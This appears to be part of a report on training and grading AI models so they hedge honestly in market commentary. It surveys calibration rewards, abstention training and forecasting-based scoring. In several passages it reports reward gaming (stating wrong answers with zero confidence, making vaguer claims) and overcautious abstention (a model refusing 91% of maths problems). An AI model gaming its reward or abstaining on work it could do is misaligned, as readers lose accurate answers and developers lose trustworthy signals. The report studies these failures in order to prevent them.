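| What the model grader judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| How sure a short text sounds (Gani and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.88 with people |
| How sure a short text sounds (Liu and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.67 with people |
| The same, with an earlier prompt | Correlation of 0.21 with people |
| Whether a reply abstains (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 88% accurate against human labels |
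| Whether a financial calculation is right (Wang) | 90–93% agreement with a fixed marking rule |

The two results from Liu and colleagues show how much the grader's instructions matter. An evaluator who changes the grader's prompt or model should compare its scores with human ratings again. A high correlation with those ratings is also not enough, because a grader that scored every text's certainty 20 points too high could still rank the texts perfectly.

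Even 88% accuracy can badly distort a rare error. Suppose a model over-hedges in 5% of its replies and the grader is wrong 12% of the time in both directions. The measured rate would be

0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12 ≈ 16%,

and nearly three quarters of the replies it flagged would be fine. If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates from a sample marked by people, it is possible to correct for them. Here the true rate is (measured rate − 0.12)/0.76, which gives 5% again.

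The paired test reduces this problem because it compares replies to the same request. A grader that rates all hedges as slightly too strong will do so whether the reply is based on 9 sales or 900, so the error will largely cancel out. This works only if the grader judges the wording without access to the data. Otherwise, seeing that there were only nine sales might lead it to read doubt into a reply.

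Ordinary software can check dates, numbers and missing values against the table, so the model grader would only have to judge how sure the reply sounds and whether it gives a cause. People should check a random sample of both the software's and the grader's results, including replies that the grader passed, because checking only flagged replies would never reveal what the grader missed.

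## Training models to hedge honestly

A publisher whose model sounds too certain or hedges too much can change the prompt, supply better data, or train the model. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. A score that counts only right answers rewards guessing, so researchers have looked for scores that also reward honest hedging or declining to answer.

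### Scoring the confidence as well as the answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q, from 0 to 1, after each answer. Their method, RLCR, gives the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers that house prices in a region rose 2% and gives a confidence of 0.8. If it is right, it earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If it is wrong, it loses 0.8² = 0.64. The same wrong answer with a confidence of 0.2 would lose only 0.04.

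If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores highest when it states its true confidence. A model that is 60% confident scores 0.36 on average if it states 0.6, 0.24 if it states 0.95, and 0.27 if it states 0.3. The first term grows with p, so the model also scores highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right.

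The reward needs both parts. With only the penalty for misplaced confidence, a model could falsely claim that prices rose 900%, state a confidence of zero and get a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar result in an experiment where training on the confidence score alone reduced a model's accuracy from 9% to zero.

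Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required two pieces of information. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which contained both pieces for a third of the questions, one piece for another third, and neither for the rest. The model therefore had to detect missing evidence, as a market commentator must. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers.

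| | Right answers, same kind of question | Calibration error | Right answers, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It was less effective at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a ranking score of only 0.69. A second model, trained only to predict whether the first model's answers were right, brought the calibration error down to 0.07, so a separate checker can provide much of the benefit but requires running two models.

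*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses logarithms instead of squares. With stated confidence q, a right answer scores ln(q) and a wrong one scores ln(1 − q). A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses 4.6 points, compared with 0.98 under the squared penalty, so this rule penalizes false certainty much more heavily. But it works badly when added to a reward for correctness, because an honest 50% guess would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero.

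Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the model's answer fixed and training only the confidence it gave afterward. On trivia questions, the calibration error of a small Llama model fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The training took a week on one graphics card, which even a small publisher could afford.

### When one paragraph makes many claims

A single confidence score can't show which sentence in a market report is doubtful. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, proposed scoring a passage by how well somebody can forecast after reading it. They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

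1. The model wrote several paragraphs on the same quiz topic. Another model merged them into one, with hedges that reflected how often each claim had appeared. A claim found in 90% of the paragraphs might become "I am 90% sure". Llama then learned to imitate these merged paragraphs.
2. Llama wrote new paragraphs. A "reader" model used each one to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a quiz question, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

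This reward suits commentary because people read it to form expectations. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that regional house prices will rise next quarter. The table shows how three passages would score.

| Chance of a rise, according to the reader | Score if prices rise | Score if they don't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, after a confident passage | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
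| 70%, after an honest passage | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 50%, after a passage that commits to nothing | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest passage scores higher than both the bluff and the empty hedge. Nobody has to define "likely" in advance, because the score depends on how the reader model interprets it. But the method assumes that the reader model interprets hedges as people do.

Band and colleagues tested this with human readers. The readers' forecasts had a calibration error of 0.116 after they read the trained model's paragraphs, compared with 0.404 for a version trained only to be accurate. Accuracy was about 60% for both. The first training stage, in which the model imitates well-hedged paragraphs, accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the error to 0.163 on its own.

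The trained model's prose was not always informative. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, it expressed doubt about most details of his career but described itself as "certain" that he had had "a profound impact" on Formula 1. Band and colleagues noticed that their models tended to make less precise claims, which are easier to get right. A market report could score well the same way by stating with certainty that mortgage rates matter to buyers. To prevent this, the quiz questions would have to cover the figures readers need.

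In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to hedge one claim at a time. They split each answer into separate facts, checked the facts against outside sources, and rewrote some of the false ones as admissions such as "I am not sure when she was born". They first trained the model to imitate the corrected answers. A second stage discouraged misplaced hedges by training the model on pairs of answers, in which the better answer hedged false claims and the worse one hedged true claims and stated false ones flatly.

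LoGU training cut the average number of false claims in Mistral 7B's biographies from 27.9 to 6.5, but it also cut the number of true claims from 17.7 to 12.3. On a test covering more topics, fewer than half of the trained Llama model's hedges concerned a specific fact that it got wrong when asked directly. The rest covered facts it knew or were too vague to be useful. LoGU's hedges are also all-or-nothing, so a model trained this way might write "I am not sure how much prices rose" when it could have given a range.

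A later method, *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), trains models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. An editor could use these scores to decide what to check, and software could remove them before publication.

Liu and Wang (2026) found in *Think Through Uncertainty* that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward, as RLCR does, worked badly for long answers. Two answers to the same question contain different claims, and those differences outweigh any difference in calibration. The model learned to give every claim high confidence. Liu and Wang therefore trained the two skills separately. They first showed the model pairs of answers with identical claims but better and worse confidence scores, then rewarded true claims without changing what it had learned about confidence.

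In that last step, a true claim earns 0.4 points and a false one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. This applies the threshold scheme of Kalai and colleagues to each claim instead of the whole answer. In biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. However, calibration error was higher than the original model's (0.189 versus 0.124), so the confidence scores would still need checking.

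Even well-placed hedges can make a report tedious if every sentence begins "I believe". *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses a separate editing step in which a model varies the wording but must keep the confidence expressed in each sentence. A publisher could use the same instruction when it edits for house style.

### Paying the model to abstain

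Sometimes the right response is to give no figure. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. With these scores, answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only if the model is more than 50% sure.

During training, the model answers each question several times. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. Replies that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If three of four replies are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know", the average is −0.75, so abstaining becomes more likely. If two are right, one is wrong and one is "I don't know", the average is 0.25, so abstaining becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on the kinds of question it usually gets wrong.

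The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained with no credit for abstaining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training with TruthRL produced 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones than training that gave no credit for abstaining. The loss of right answers was larger for a Qwen model without documents. Averaged over four tests, its right answers were 18.6% with TruthRL and 28.6% with the other training, so readers would have lost about a third of the useful answers. But wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%, and most publishers would probably accept that exchange.

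Too large a reward for abstaining can reduce right answers more than wrong ones. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for "I don't know" from 0 to 0.5 for the Llama model, wrong answers fell by another 3.6 points, but right answers fell by 6.1.

A fixed reward also builds one level of caution into the model, but a headline figure may need more certainty than a passing remark. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* trains a model to follow a stated confidence target instead. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state its confidence and averages the reward over every possible threshold. If all thresholds count equally, this average equals the RLCR reward, so a model that learns to state its confidence honestly also learns when to abstain. An editor could then require 90% confidence for headlines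 and 70% elsewhere without retraining the model.

For systems that retrieve documents, *CalibraRL* (2026) increases the reward for abstaining on a question when more of the model's sampled answers to it are wrong. This seems well suited to market data, where the same model may have plenty of evidence for national growth and almost none for a small town.

### Training, prompting and better inputs

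Training takes more work than adding a sentence to a prompt, so the gain has to justify the extra work. The table compares several changes, using results from Damani et al., Band et al., and Wei et al.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Qwen to analyse its uncertainty | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Train Qwen with RLCR | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Ask GPT-4 to state probabilities | Reader's calibration error | 0.22 | 0.21 |
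| Show GPT-4 eight well-hedged examples instead of eight ordinary ones | Reader's calibration error | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Give Llama retrieved documents | Wrong answers | 44.5% | 43.5% |
| Train Llama with TruthRL, with the same documents | Wrong answers | 43.5% | 19.4% |

Asking models to express uncertainty barely helped, but showing GPT-4 examples of good hedging helped a good deal. A publisher that can't train its model could start by showing it examples, such as the sound version of the report on nine house sales. The models tested are old, and a current one may respond better to a plain request.

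Retrieval increased Llama's right answers by almost nine points but hardly reduced its wrong ones, and the model abstained half as often. Retrieved documents can evidently make a model more likely to answer without making it any better at detecting when they don't contain the answer.

Training can't replace missing information either. If a table shows a 6% rise but not the number of sales, even a perfectly calibrated model can only guess how reliable the figure is. A publisher can make the reference period, release date, source and sample size required fields, and have its software block the report request if any of them is blank. None of the training experiments described here tested such fields. The closest evidence comes from Kim and Hwang's evidence card for Korean rental deposits, which made models much more likely to mention the key period.

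Required fields give the model the number of sales, and training could teach it to hedge more when that number is nine than when it is 900. A publisher should probably begin with the fields, because they are easy to add and software can check them.

### How trained hedges go wrong

A model can learn to express uncertainty without learning when uncertainty is warranted. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports evidence that models' stated confidence may imitate language in their training data rather than reflect real uncertainty. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prompted models. When asked to hedge, these models often wrote that they had no detailed information about a person's early life, whereas trained models more often named a missing fact, such as a birth date.

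Training a model to say "I don't know" can badly reduce its accuracy. In one of the methods they compared with TruthRL, Wei and colleagues trained a model to give that answer to questions it had never got right in 256 attempts. The model then abstained on 91% of the problems in a school maths test, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 2%. It had learned to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. TruthRL's accuracy on the same problems was 85%.

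Calibration also transfers imperfectly to new subjects. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to an average of 0.21 on the six other tests. That was less than half the error of ordinary training, but a gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would mislead many readers. On some unfamiliar subjects, RLCR's confidence in competing answers added up to more than 100%, as if a report gave a 70% chance that prices had risen and a 60% chance that they had fallen.

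Rewarding Doubt cut the calibration error on medical questions from 0.448 to 0.115 but did not improve it on common-sense questions. A publisher therefore can't assume that a model trained on trivia will hedge well about house prices. It would need to run something like the paired test on the kind of report it publishes.

Later training can undo the work if the graders like certainty. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite research by Leng and others, who found that reward models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence. Even a small preference of this kind matters. If a grader adds b × q to the RLCR reward, the model does best by stating

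q = p + b/2.

With b = 0.2, a model that is 60% sure should claim to be 70% sure. Developers could correct the grader or retest calibration after each later training stage.

Users sometimes prefer hedged answers. In Yang and colleagues' study, people rated answers most helpful, above the unhedged originals, when the training aimed to hedge about 20% of the claims. A target of 60% made the answers less helpful and less fluent. A market report based on thin data may need more hedges than readers like, which is a reason to shorten it instead of hedging every sentence.

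### From quiz questions to market data

The experiments above used trivia, maths, science, medicine and biographies, not market commentary. The closest work trains models to forecast real events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model gave the probability of an event and, once the outcome was known, received the negative of its Brier score as its reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied several scoring rules to 8,041 questions drawn from news, including economics and business. On the 965 questions held back for testing, the model trained on the Brier score averaged 0.165, better than the roughly 0.204 a forecaster would get by always giving the overall frequency of "yes".

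These models produce a probability and not a paragraph, but Band and colleagues' method could connect the two. A developer could train a model on data releases as follows:

1. Freeze the data as they stood on one day, such as October 29, 2026, when BEA's first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4%.
2. Have the model write a short report from those data.
3. Show only the report to a reader model and ask it for the chance that BEA's next estimate will be 4% or higher.
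4. Score the reader's forecast when BEA publishes that estimate, which in this case was 4.3%.

A report that stated only "The economy is growing at 3.4%" might lead the reader to assign a 2% chance to such a revision. One that described the usual size of revisions might lead the reader to assign 16%. Under the squared penalty, the first report would lose 0.96 points and the second 0.71. But a report that predicted a boom without evidence would have done better than either in this case, so the model would need to learn from many releases.

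*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that prices from busy prediction markets, where people bet on events, are better training targets than single outcomes, which are too noisy. That might work for national inflation, but a small town's house prices are unlikely to attract enough bets.

Old releases would provide many more examples, but the model may have learned what happened next during training. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) went further and trained only on events from after its base model came out. About a third of its 2,113 training questions concerned finance or cryptocurrency.

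To train a model on thin data without waiting for new releases, a developer could take a city with thousands of recorded sales, hide its name, and give the model only nine sales from each quarter. It could draw as many of these samples as it needed. The reader would use the model's report to estimate the chance that the average price across all the sales had risen, and the developer would already know whether it had. If the true rise were 2% and prices varied as much as in the small town with nine sales, samples of nine would show a fall about 45% of the time, compared with about 12% for samples of 900. A model that wrote equally confident reports from both would lose points on the small samples.

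Developers can also easily create examples with missing data by deleting a figure, then reward the model for saying what is missing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that benchmarks can already score abstention when the supplied material doesn't contain the answer. Abstention is harder to score when the answer exists but the model can't work it out.

A developer could not score causal claims this way. BEA's next release will show whether growth was 3.4% or 4.3%, but not whether gasoline prices made households spend less. That would require knowing what households would have spent if gasoline had been cheaper, and no agency publishes that figure. Rewarding the model for agreeing with newspapers would only teach it to repeat popular explanations.

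A developer could still train a model not to invent causes. The model would lose points for offering any explanation of an artificial price series, like those in the J.P. Morgan tests. The developer would also need to include examples with a real explanation, such as a company's statement about its own sales, and reward the model for reporting it with the source. Otherwise the model might learn never to mention causes. This training would score whether a cause had a source, but not whether the source was right.
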